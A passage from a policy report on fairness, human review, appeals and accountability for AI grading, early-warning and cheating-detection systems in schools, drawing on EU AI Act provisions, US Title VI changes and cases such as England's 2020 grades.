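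If a gap exceeds the tolerance, the provider should have to explain it, and the school should ask whether another model, input or threshold would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. Exceeding the tolerance should not always lead to a ban.

### Small groups and ABROCA

If a school has 60 students from one minority who are not at risk, and its system wrongly flags six of them, the false alarm rate is 10%. But the 95% range runs from about 5% to 20%, which is nearly the whole gap between groups A and B. Combining data from several years or schools narrows the range. Merging different minorities does too, but may hide the problem the school is looking for. For a group of eight students, staff can read every file, and they will learn more from that than from a percentage.

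Researchers in education often summarise bias with a single number, ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area). They draw the curve behind the AUC separately for each group. ABROCA is the area between the two curves, counted as positive whichever curve is higher:

ABROCA = ∫ |share found in group A at false alarm rate x − share found in group B at x| dx, for x from 0 to 1

Unlike comparing AUCs, it detects curves that cross. A model can be better for group A at strict thresholds and for group B at lenient ones, which can make the two AUCs equal despite the difference.

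ABROCA can't be negative, so random variation tends to push it up. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) simulated models that were equally accurate for two groups, with a true AUC of 0.8 for each. With 100 test students, the median ABROCA was 0.08 and the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03. With 1,000 students, the median was still 0.03. A researcher could easily mistake these values for proof of bias.

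*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) offers a better test. The evaluator shuffles the group labels at random many times and recalculates ABROCA each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This guards against false findings of bias, but the test can still miss real bias when samples are small. With 1,000 test students split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' true AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a gap of 0.05, even 2,000 students were too few. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 students. Borchers warns that many published studies are too small to support a conclusion either way, so a provider's statement that it "found no significant bias" means little without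 the sample sizes.

ABROCA also doesn't measure what happens at the threshold a school has chosen. In the example district, the results for both groups could lie on the same curve, with group B further along it. ABROCA would then be zero, even though the groups' false alarm rates are 4.8% and 20.5%. ABROCA may help researchers compare models, but a school's requirements should use the error rates of the actual flags.

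### Testing again after deployment

A pre-purchase test covers one version of the system and one set of students, so the school should repeat it every year and whenever the provider updates the model or the school changes the threshold. The school can use early signs, such as failed ninth-grade courses, in place of graduation outcomes until those are known.

Effective help makes correct warnings look like false alarms, so it can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose support keeps 45 of the 450 correctly flagged students in group B on course to graduate, while group A gets no effective support. Precision in group B falls from 50% to 45%, and its false alarm rate rises from 20.5% to 22.0%, even though the model has not changed and group B is better off. The school therefore needs a record of who received help.

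When a tool flags suspected misconduct, staff should also review a random sample of the students it didn't flag. Otherwise they will find misconduct only among flagged students, and next year's fairness test will repeat the tool's bias.

### Who has to prove what

A student who suspects bias rarely has data on other students, and a Dutch case shows how the law can deal with this. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that exam software had trouble detecting her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself during tests. She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on equal treatment.

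In December 2022 the Institute held that she had presented enough evidence to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. Her evidence included her own experience and research showing that face detection can work less well on darker skin. She did not have to examine the software or show that anyone meant to disadvantage her. The university then had to prove that it had not discriminated.

In October 2023, the Institute accepted, based on records from her examinations, that the software had not put her at a disadvantage, but it held that the university should have handled her complaint more carefully. It did not rule out that such software discriminates in other situations.

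This seems a sensible division of the work, because the university had the records and the student did not. It also gives schools a reason to keep logs and test for differences between groups before anyone complains. But the outcome depended on one student's sessions, so it doesn't show that the software works equally well for everyone with darker skin.

### Unequal effects or intent

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, even if unintended, unless the organisation can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Federal enforcement in the United States has moved away from this approach.

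Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most colleges. Federal regulations long went further by barring methods with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the government.

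An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations in December. The Education Department followed in July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately. It will now pursue only intentional discrimination. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, point out that state civil rights laws still apply and expect a legal challenge. The Education Department's civil rights office has moved to the Justice Department. Klein (2026), in *Top House Democrat Launches Bid to Undo Trump's Ed. Dept. Scramble*, reports on a bill to move it back.

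The legal case for requiring intent is substantial. The Department of Justice argues that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Sandoval*, and that Congress has never extended it. It adds that liability for unequal outcomes pushes schools to treat students differently by race to balance their numbers, which the Constitution forbids. The U.S. Department of Education objects that demographic data alone could put a school in breach even if it had applied a neutral policy fairly.

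Opponents think the change removes the only workable protection. *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that about 60 civil rights and education groups condemned it. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, argues that intent is harder to prove. She also says her office sometimes looked at unequal discipline rates and found no unjustified impact, which suggests that it did not always decide cases on numbers alone. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund expects a wider effect, because the old rules made districts consider unintended discrimination when they wrote their policies, even if enforcement was weak. Critics also object that the department skipped the usual public consultation. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the old regulations were valid, since in *Sandoval*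 it only assumed they were.

An intent test is particularly unsuited to predictive models. A company that trains a model to be accurate usually doesn't want to disadvantage anyone, and no motive can be found in a network's weights. Pocornie would have had to show that her university chose the software because it would work badly for Black students. But the example of groups A and B shows that different base rates alone can produce a large gap in one error rate, so an unequal effect shouldn't be enough to prove discrimination. Requiring the school to justify the gap, as EU law does, seems the better rule for these systems.

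American districts can still write that rule into their contracts, and federal policy doesn't stop them from measuring gaps between groups. Pillsbury's *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule* notes that the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance recommended evaluating the racial impact of neutral criteria. Correcting a gap carries more legal risk than measuring it. A separate threshold for each race would treat individual students differently by race, so a court might well strike it down. Dropping an input that adds little accuracy, or choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, is much easier to defend because it applies the same rule to every student.

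## Providing human review and appeal

An AI system can treat every group alike and still be wrong about one student. Schools usually promise that a person will catch such mistakes, which can mean that a teacher checks the result before it takes effect or that the student can challenge it afterwards. Requirements should cover both. Checking beforehand protects students who never learn that anything went wrong, such as a ninth-grader whom an early-warning system failed to flag, while appeals bring in facts that only the student has.

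### What the law counts as human review

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements apply to the listed education uses from December 2027.

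Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers only to enable awareness of the bias, which an on-screen warning might arguably do. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets how long a reviewer should spend on a case or requires anyone to check whether reviewers catch mistakes. The Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a failing grade.

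Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

An organisation might try to avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision, but the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score,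 and the lender could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling depends on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Whether Article 22 applies could therefore depend on a school's own records. If a tool recommends rejecting 200 applicants and staff reject 198 of them, the recommendation looks like the decision. If staff admit 60 of the 200, it probably doesn't. The Court gave no figure for the cases in between. A university that runs its own model could also argue that the ruling concerned a score passed from one organisation to another, although the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't seem to depend on that.

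Article 22 may become weaker. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

California has the most precise definition of human involvement. From January 2027, its privacy regulator, the CPPA, will regulate businesses that use technology to make significant decisions, including decisions about educational enrolment, without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they:

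- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A business must normally let people opt out of the automated process, but it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must consider any information the person submits. The rules cover businesses, so they don't apply to public schools, but any school could copy the definition.

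Any use of the definition would need to take account of its purpose. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology whose output people used as "a key factor" in their own decisions, but the regulator later dropped this to make the rules simpler to implement. As a result, a business that meets the three conditions is exempt from all the rules on automated decisions, including those on notice and access to information. A private college could rank its applicants by machine, have a trained officer review each file in a way that meets the conditions, and have no obligations to the applicants under these rules.

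### Teachers who accept a wrong score

A recent experiment with teachers suggests that it would be unwise to count on that officer to notice a mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 Greek teachers student work with a deliberately wrong score, according to EducationHQ's summary of their study in *PNAS Nexus*. They told some teachers that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague. When the score was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger if the score carried the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

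These teachers would seem to meet all of California's conditions, since they knew what a score meant, had the student's work in front of them, and could give a different grade. However, the 22% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many marks a student would lose. If teachers typically left one mark of an unfair deduction in place when they believed a colleague had made it, they would leave about 1.2 marks when they believed a machine had. Most of the error in this example comes from seeing any earlier score, whether a colleague or a machine gave it.

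Teachers may also accept AI-written marking criteria. In the pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), 13 of 19 teachers returned a survey. Over 60% of respondents had been able to use the AI-written marking guides in class, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major changes. The guides may have been good, but teachers who read them hastily would also have made few changes.

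Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when someone objects and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify doing so and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

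His argument applies most clearly to tools that flag suspected cheating, since the reviewer may have little evidence besides the flag. It is less convincing for essays, because a teacher can read an essay and mark it independently. But he is right to demand evidence in both cases, and a school can provide it fairly easily.

### Time, independent marks and authority

Suppose a school has 1,000 machine-scored essays and 20 hours of teachers' time. If teachers look at every essay, they have 72 seconds for each, which is enough to glance at the score and agree. If they spend ten minutes on each essay, they can read only 120, but they can mark those properly. The second plan is better, as long as the school doesn't tell the other 880 students that a teacher reviewed their work.

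Teachers should mark those 120 essays before they see the machine's scores. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes a similar process for every exam, in which a person marks first and the software sends any question where the two marks differ widely to another person, such as a senior academic. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) likewise compares human and machine grades on 70 handwritten exams to find inconsistent marking. Marking first prevents the machine from influencing the teacher but doesn't save the teacher any time, so schools that buy a scorer to reduce workload will want the machine to mark first.

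Institutions that grade exams with AI have to choose which answers people read. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting full marks awarded by the AI and having people concentrate on partly correct or ambiguous answers. This is sensible for an ordinary exam, where undeserved full marks hurt nobody else, but it is less fair when students compete for places, because one student's undeserved marks can put another at a disadvantage.

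Marks near a grade boundary also need human review, but it can be hard to tell which marks those are. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that the AI's total scores had a correlation of 0.97 with a human's and averaged 0.68 marks higher, but the disagreements mattered most for students at the boundaries. A study of British university essays described by the University of Cambridge found that every AI system gave marks closer to the middle than human markers did. On average, essays that a person had marked at 75 got several points less, and those marked at 50 got several points more.

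A first-class mark in Britain usually starts at 70. If a school sends only machine marks from 68 to 72 to a teacher for review, it will miss work that deserved a 73 but received a 67. The school should therefore set the range after testing how far the machine's marks differ from its own teachers' marks.

Reviewers also need real authority to disagree with the machine. If they have to justify a decision only when they overrule it, agreeing is less work, and tired reviewers will probably agree more often. Requiring a sentence of reasons either way removes that incentive.

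Finally, the school should monitor how often reviewers overrule the machine, though this figure means little by itself. A rate of 2% could mean that the machine makes few mistakes or that reviewers are missing them. To find out which, the school can have other teachers mark a random sample of 200 essays without seeing any score. If they find the machine was wrong on 16, or 8%, reviewers who overrule 2% are catching at most a quarter of the mistakes. Even if the true error rate were only 5%, they would be catching at most two in five. A quicker test is to plant some wrong scores among the real ones and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as the school removes any they miss before students get their results.

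### What rescoring has shown in Texas

Texas selects machine-scored answers for human review partly by how confident the scoring engine is. Kieser and colleagues recommend something similar for early-warning systems, where a very uncertain prediction should prompt the teacher to look more closely at the student. Selecting cases this way misses mistakes made with high confidence. Since Texas guarantees human scoring for only a quarter of answers, most students may depend on a rescore to correct such a mistake.

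In 2024 the Dallas school district asked the state to rescore about 4,600 tests, and roughly 44% received higher scores. That figure isn't the scoring engine's error rate, because the district presumably chose tests it thought had scored too low, and rescoring unusually low results tends to raise them even when a person gave the original scores. To measure the engine's errors, Texas would have to rescore a random sample of answers the engine had scored and, for comparison, a random sample that people had scored.

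The Dallas result is better evidence about access to appeals. About 2,000 students got a higher score because their district requested rescores, and similar students elsewhere may have kept the lower one. Texas has charged $50 for a rescore and waived the fee if the score rises. A district with little money therefore has a reason to request fewer rescores, although its students are no less likely to have wrong scores. Requests rose quickly in 2026, so the cost of deciding them also matters to the state.

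### What an appeal procedure has to settle

The table gives one possible set of rules for two kinds of appeal.

| | Machine-scored essay | Accusation of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the student | Ten school days after the result | Ten school days after receiving the evidence |
| Deadline for the school | Before the grade affects a place or course | Before any penalty starts |
| What the student receives | The essay, score, marking guide and reasons | The flag, the tool's error rates and all other evidence |
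| Who decides | A teacher who has not seen the score | A panel without the accuser |
| Who has to prove what | Nobody; the teacher marks the essay afresh | The school proves the misconduct |
| Cost to the student | None | None |

It is easy to forget that appeals need to be decided before the school's deadline. A university applicant whose appeal succeeds in October gains little if the course filled up in August.

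It is harder to decide whether an appeal can lower a mark. If it can, students just above a boundary will be afraid to appeal, even when they have good reason to think the machine marked them wrongly. If it can't, everyone has an incentive to appeal, and students with confident parents will gain most from the ordinary variation between markers. When a machine gave the first mark, ruling out lower marks seems fairer, because the student didn't choose machine marking. The school can limit the advantage to students with confident parents by having a person reread every essay near a boundary, whether or not the student appeals.

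The burden of proof also depends on what is at stake. If a student disputes a grade, the work can be marked again, so neither side has to prove an error. A student disputing a placement or a refusal of admission should only have to identify a plausible error, such as a wrong absence count, because they can't be expected to prove how the model used the figure. The school should then have to show that the result would be the same without the error.

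An appeal can also uncover a fault that affected other people. For example, if a student finds that the scorer ignored everything after a page break in her essay, the school should search its logs for other essays with page breaks, rescore them all and tell those students, whether or not they appealed. Houston's handling of a known mistake shows the risk of relying on the provider's goodwill for this. The contract should state who pays for the rescoring.

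### England's 2020 grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Schools instead estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The estimates would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% in 2019. The exams regulator, Ofqual, wanted grades to keep their value from year to year, so it used a model to lower them.

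For each subject at each school, the model calculated the share of students who should get each grade:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade from 2017 to 2019. The model used students' results at 16 to predict the share who would get it, which is q for the class of 2020 and p for the earlier students. The proportion of the 2020 class with earlier results on record is r.

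Suppose 10% of a school's past mathematics students got an A*. If the predicted share of A*s, based on students' earlier results, is 15% for the new class and 12% for past classes, and 90% of the new class have earlier results, the new class's share of A*s is 10% + 0.9 × 3%, or 12.7%. In a class of 30, that is roughly the top four students in the teachers' ranking. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results in line with earlier years. It did not use teachers' estimated grades for large classes. If a school had never had an A* and its new students had earlier results similar to those of past students, even a brilliant student could hardly get one.

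Ofqual made an exception for small classes. For classes of five or fewer students, it used the teachers' grades, and for classes of between five and 15, it gave those grades less weight as class size increased. Class size took account of past years as well as 2020. The exception made statistical sense, because the results of four past students are a poor basis for predicting those of the next four. But small classes are more common in private schools, so private school students kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools, and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The exception probably explains part of that difference.

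Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, including 3.5% by two grades or more, and raised 2.2%.

Ofqual had consulted on the principles beforehand and published the formula in a technical report on results day. Anyone with a school's figures could follow the main calculation, which helped critics find its weaknesses quickly. Publication helped students much less, because the formula relied on their school's past results and, apart from the ranking, used almost nothing about their own work in the subject that they could dispute.

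The appeal rules made this worse. Only schools could appeal to the exam board, and mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure. Ofqual later allowed appeals from schools that could show their past results were a poor guide, for example because of a major change in their intake. A student could not appeal by arguing that she was better than her school's history suggested or that her teachers had ranked her too low, so nobody could correct the method's most likely errors.

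Shortly before results day, the education secretary promised that students could rely on a mock exam grade in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after protests, it abandoned the model's grades and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The same applied to the exams taken at 16, whose results came out three days later.

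Ofqual could reasonably defend its model because the teachers' grades were inflated and the model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as ministers had asked. But a model can get the national totals right and still give many students the wrong grade. Ofqual's test on 2019 data also overstated the model's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for that year and instead ranked students by their actual exam results.

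Thousands of teachers supplied rankings for the model to use, but no one looked at a student's work after the model had produced a grade. A school authority should also estimate how many appeals it will receive before it uses a system. The model lowered around 280,000 A-level grades. If students had been able to appeal even a quarter of those grades on the merits, someone would have had to decide 70,000 cases in the few weeks before university courses began.

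### Accusations based on AI-writing detectors

Human review of an AI-writing detector's result is difficult because a teacher can't determine by rereading an essay whether AI wrote it. The detector's error rates therefore matter more than those of an automated essay scorer.

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, and the detector catches 80% of those. The share of innocent students among the accused depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

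| False alarm rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Innocent share of those accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 800 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |

The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote only 200 of 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 160 AI-written essays and 98 honest ones, so 38% of the accused would be innocent.

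The lowest rate in the table is Pangram's on scientific abstracts. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), also found that Pangram raised almost no false alarms on medium-length and long passages. The best current detectors are much better than their reputation. But some other products are far less reliable, and good results on published prose don't guarantee good results on the work of a 15-year-old writing in her second language. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. That figure is a reason to test current detectors on such essays, but it doesn't predict how they will do, because most of the products in the study have since changed.

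All seven detectors flagged the same 18 or so essays. A teacher who checks a suspicious essay with a second detector may therefore get the same wrong result and take it as confirmation.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are random, a student who writes 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't random, so the risk is higher for students whose writing style the detector often misclassifies.

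Courts have considered what evidence a school had beyond an AI detector's flag. In 2024 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to undo its punishment of a student for using AI in a history project. Turnitin's detector had flagged the work, but the teacher had also checked the revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that didn't exist. In 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a first-year student it had disciplined after Turnitin flagged his history essay. The Massachusetts decision was only preliminary and neither court set a general rule for detectors, but a school that relies only on a detector's flag is taking a risk.

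The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews university students' complaints in England and Wales, says that the university has to prove misconduct. A student should not have to prove that she wrote her own essay, which may be impossible. Drafts and revision histories can help her, but an honest student who wrote on paper or in one sitting may have none, so a school shouldn't treat their absence as evidence of guilt. Asking her to explain her argument and sources is more informative, if the questioner doesn't know the detector's score and allows for nerves.

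Some institutions have decided that AI detectors do more harm than good. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed around a quarter of all cases after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. A school that keeps a detector could treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student but not allow it as evidence at a hearing. The school would then need evidence that the student can respond to, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

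## Assigning responsibility, auditing and enforcing

When a student wins an appeal and gets a new mark, someone still has to find out whether the same fault affected other students, pay for the rescoring and decide whether to keep using the system. The provider knows how the system works and the school knows what happened to its students, so each can plausibly claim that the other should have noticed the fault. The table shows one way to assign these tasks in advance.

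| Stage | Provider | School or examination body |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Tests the system and documents the results | Assesses the risks to its own students |
| Contract | Accepts audits, deadlines and the cost of its errors | Names a person who answers for the system |
| Acceptance | Supplies the exact version it will run | Tests that version on local work before paying in full |
| Use | Tracks performance across all customers | Compares samples with human judgement |
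| Fault | Finds the cause and warns other customers | Stops using the system, corrects results and tells students |
| Withdrawal | Returns the data, then deletes its copies | Does the work another way |

### Providers that assess themselves

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its product. These must state which managers and staff are responsible for what. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements.

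For the listed educational uses, providers generally carry out this check themselves. They review their own procedures and technical documentation, sign a declaration that the system complies and add the CE mark. A CE mark on an essay scorer therefore means only that its provider believes the scorer complies. In July 2026 the European Union added a list of the kinds of system that outside assessors can specialise in, which includes biometric systems but not educational ones.

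Self-assessment is cheap, and few outside bodies could assess an automated essay scorer today. But because most of the technical standards are still unpublished, the provider both interprets the accuracy requirement and decides whether its system meets it. The provider's signed declaration of conformity still has some value, because it makes the provider legally responsible and an authority can demand the technical documentation behind it. The European Commission can also require outside assessment of educational systems without a new law.

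Older systems may be exempt from these duties for years. The Act covers a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A state university could therefore buy an admissions tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied, while a private college with the same tool might never be subject to them.

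### When a school becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a school takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk. If a university's IT department loads a marking guide into a chatbot and offers it to lecturers for grading final essays, the university has probably become the provider of a high-risk system and would need its own quality management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment. It is less clear whether a school becomes a provider when one teacher pastes essays into a chatbot for grading.

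The July 2026 amendments require the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which chatbot companies can easily do in their terms. The exception is defensible, since a company can't document every use that customers invent, but it leaves the school with duties it can hardly perform alone.

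According to testimony to the US Senate HELP Committee, the vast majority of educational software is consumer technology with an educational layer on top. A company that adds that layer and sells the result for grading is the provider, and Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model. A school that wants machine grading is therefore much better off buying a product sold for that purpose than adapting a chatbot itself.

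### An impact assessment before the contract

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the impact of a listed system on fundamental rights before they first use it. Private schools would probably count as providers of public services. The assessment describes how and how often the school will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what the school will do if harm occurs. The school then notifies the national authority of the results.

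Schools can reuse parts of the impact assessment they already do under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. This saves work, but a copied assessment may miss the main risk, because a school could handle its data properly and still give a student the wrong grade.

The Federation of American Scientists' June memo, *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), proposes that US states require a public assessment of any system that influences grading, placement or discipline, with a summary of two or three pages for parents. The district would have to report error rates and known limitations, name the team responsible for oversight and state whether that team has enough staff. The staffing requirement is the most practical of these, because a team can't carry out oversight without staff. A separate checklist covers who validated the product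 and whether they gain from its sale.

One passage in the memo allows a district to finish the assessment just before it switches the system on. That is too late because the district may already have paid, and few officials want to find a serious fault in something they have just bought.

The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for school districts, is stricter. A district would need independent evidence that a product is safe, protects privacy and works before giving it to students. The Center's director, Shaleen Title, discussed the policy with Wintersmith and Rath (2026) in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*. The policy's main advantage is that companies could no longer use whole districts as test sites. But independent evidence about a new product can only come from somebody trying it, so the policy also needs small, supervised pilots.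 The policy covers tools for students to use, so it appears to exclude a dropout model that only staff see.

### Contract terms and the acceptance test

The Federation of American Scientists wants states to write model contract clauses that districts can copy. The clauses include a right to an independent audit, yearly performance updates, termination for serious failures and certified deletion of data when the contract ends. For a system that scores or ranks students, the contract should also set a minimum accuracy, a deadline for reporting faults and a rule on who pays to correct results.

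An acceptance test shows whether the product meets that minimum on the school's own work. Its size should depend on the error the school fears most, such as a score at least two points off. If teachers re-mark n essays and find no such error, the school can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For all but very small tests, p is about 3/n. Finding no such errors in 30 essays therefore rules out only rates above about 10%, and the school would need 300 error-free essays to rule out rates above about 1%. At ten minutes an essay, re-marking 300 takes 50 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a system that will mark thousands.

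### The collapse of Los Angeles's supplier

Contract terms offer little protection if the supplier fails. In 2023 the Los Angeles school district agreed to pay AllHere, a small company, up to $6 million over five years for Ed, a chatbot meant to give students and parents personalised help. The district launched Ed on 20 March 2024. On 14 June AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, soon switched the chatbot off. The company filed for bankruptcy in August. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. They allege that the company claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020 but had earned only about $11,000.

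A former senior engineer also told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot shared students' personal information with outside companies that didn't need it, against the district's rules. The Federation of American Scientists presents this misuse as fact, though the public evidence seems to be mainly the engineer's account.

A right to damages or certified deletion doesn't help much against a company with no money and no staff. Paying in stages for working software and keeping student data on its own systems would have protected the district better. Checking AllHere's accounts might have helped too, although if the charges are true, professional investors believed its false figures.

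### Monitoring, incident reports and suspension

Once a high-risk system is in use, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it operates. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think using it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

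Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. But an ordinary marking error may not count as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Marking down one ethnic group would probably count, but taking two points off a thousand students at random might not, even if some of them lost university places.

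A contract can close this gap by defining an incident as any fault that may have changed the results of more than, say, ten students. The Federation of American Scientists suggests telling affected families and the state within a set time, such as 48 to 72 hours. It also recommends that a district's permission to use a system expire after three years unless the system has proved accurate and useful. That term would suit an essay scorer, but a dropout model for ninth-graders would come up for renewal a year before its first students were due to graduate, so the district would have to judge it on early signs.

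### Massachusetts, 2025

In July 2025 a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, read her students' essays from the state tests and thought some of the scores made no sense. Her district told the state, which contacted its testing contractor, Cognia. The company found that its AI had wrongly scored about 1,400 essays, out of roughly 750,000 statewide, and rescored them. NBC10 Boston reported that 145 districts had at least one affected student.

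The state already had people give a second reading to about 10% of the machine-scored essays as a check. If those essays were a random sample, they probably included about 140 of the wrong scores. But 140 errors among 75,000 second readings would lower the overall rate of agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice in an average. To find the errors, someone would have had to look at the largest disagreements one by one.

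The teacher could find the fault because she had both the essays and the scores. An examination body that sends schools only the results loses this check, even though the check would require almost no resources from it.

### One wrongly scored batch of essays

In a hypothetical European case, an examination body uses a supplier's software to mark 36,000 school-leaving essays in 30 batches of 1,200. The supplier has fitted a separate scorer to each question. After an update, the software marks one batch of answers to question 2 with the scorer for question 3. It treats good answers as off-topic and scores them an average of 1.5 points too low on a six-point scale.

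| | Record that would expose the fault | What each must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (provider) | A log of which scorer marked which question | Fix the software, search for other mismatches and warn other customers |
| Examination body (deployer) | The average score of each batch, and teachers' marks for a sample from it | Withhold or withdraw the results, have the batch re-marked and issue new grades |
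| School | The essays beside their scores | Report its suspicion and reverse any decision based on the wrong scores |

The supplier could have caught the mismatch before anyone saw a score. Article 17 requires the supplier to have testing procedures, and a sensible one would stop the software from running if the two question numbers differ.

If the supplier misses the fault, the examination body can still catch it by checking each batch separately. The fault lowers the average across all 36,000 essays by only 0.05 points, but it lowers the faulty batch's average by 1.5, which would stand out if batches normally differ by about 0.2. Teachers could also mark ten essays from every batch, a total of 300 essays, which would take 50 hours. If the gap between teacher and machine marks usually has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average gap over ten essays has a standard error of 0.22, so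 a gap of 1.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The school is neither provider nor deployer here, so the Act gives it no duty to check. It may still be the first to notice a problem, as in Lowell. Without the essays, its teachers would probably attribute the low scores to a weak year group.

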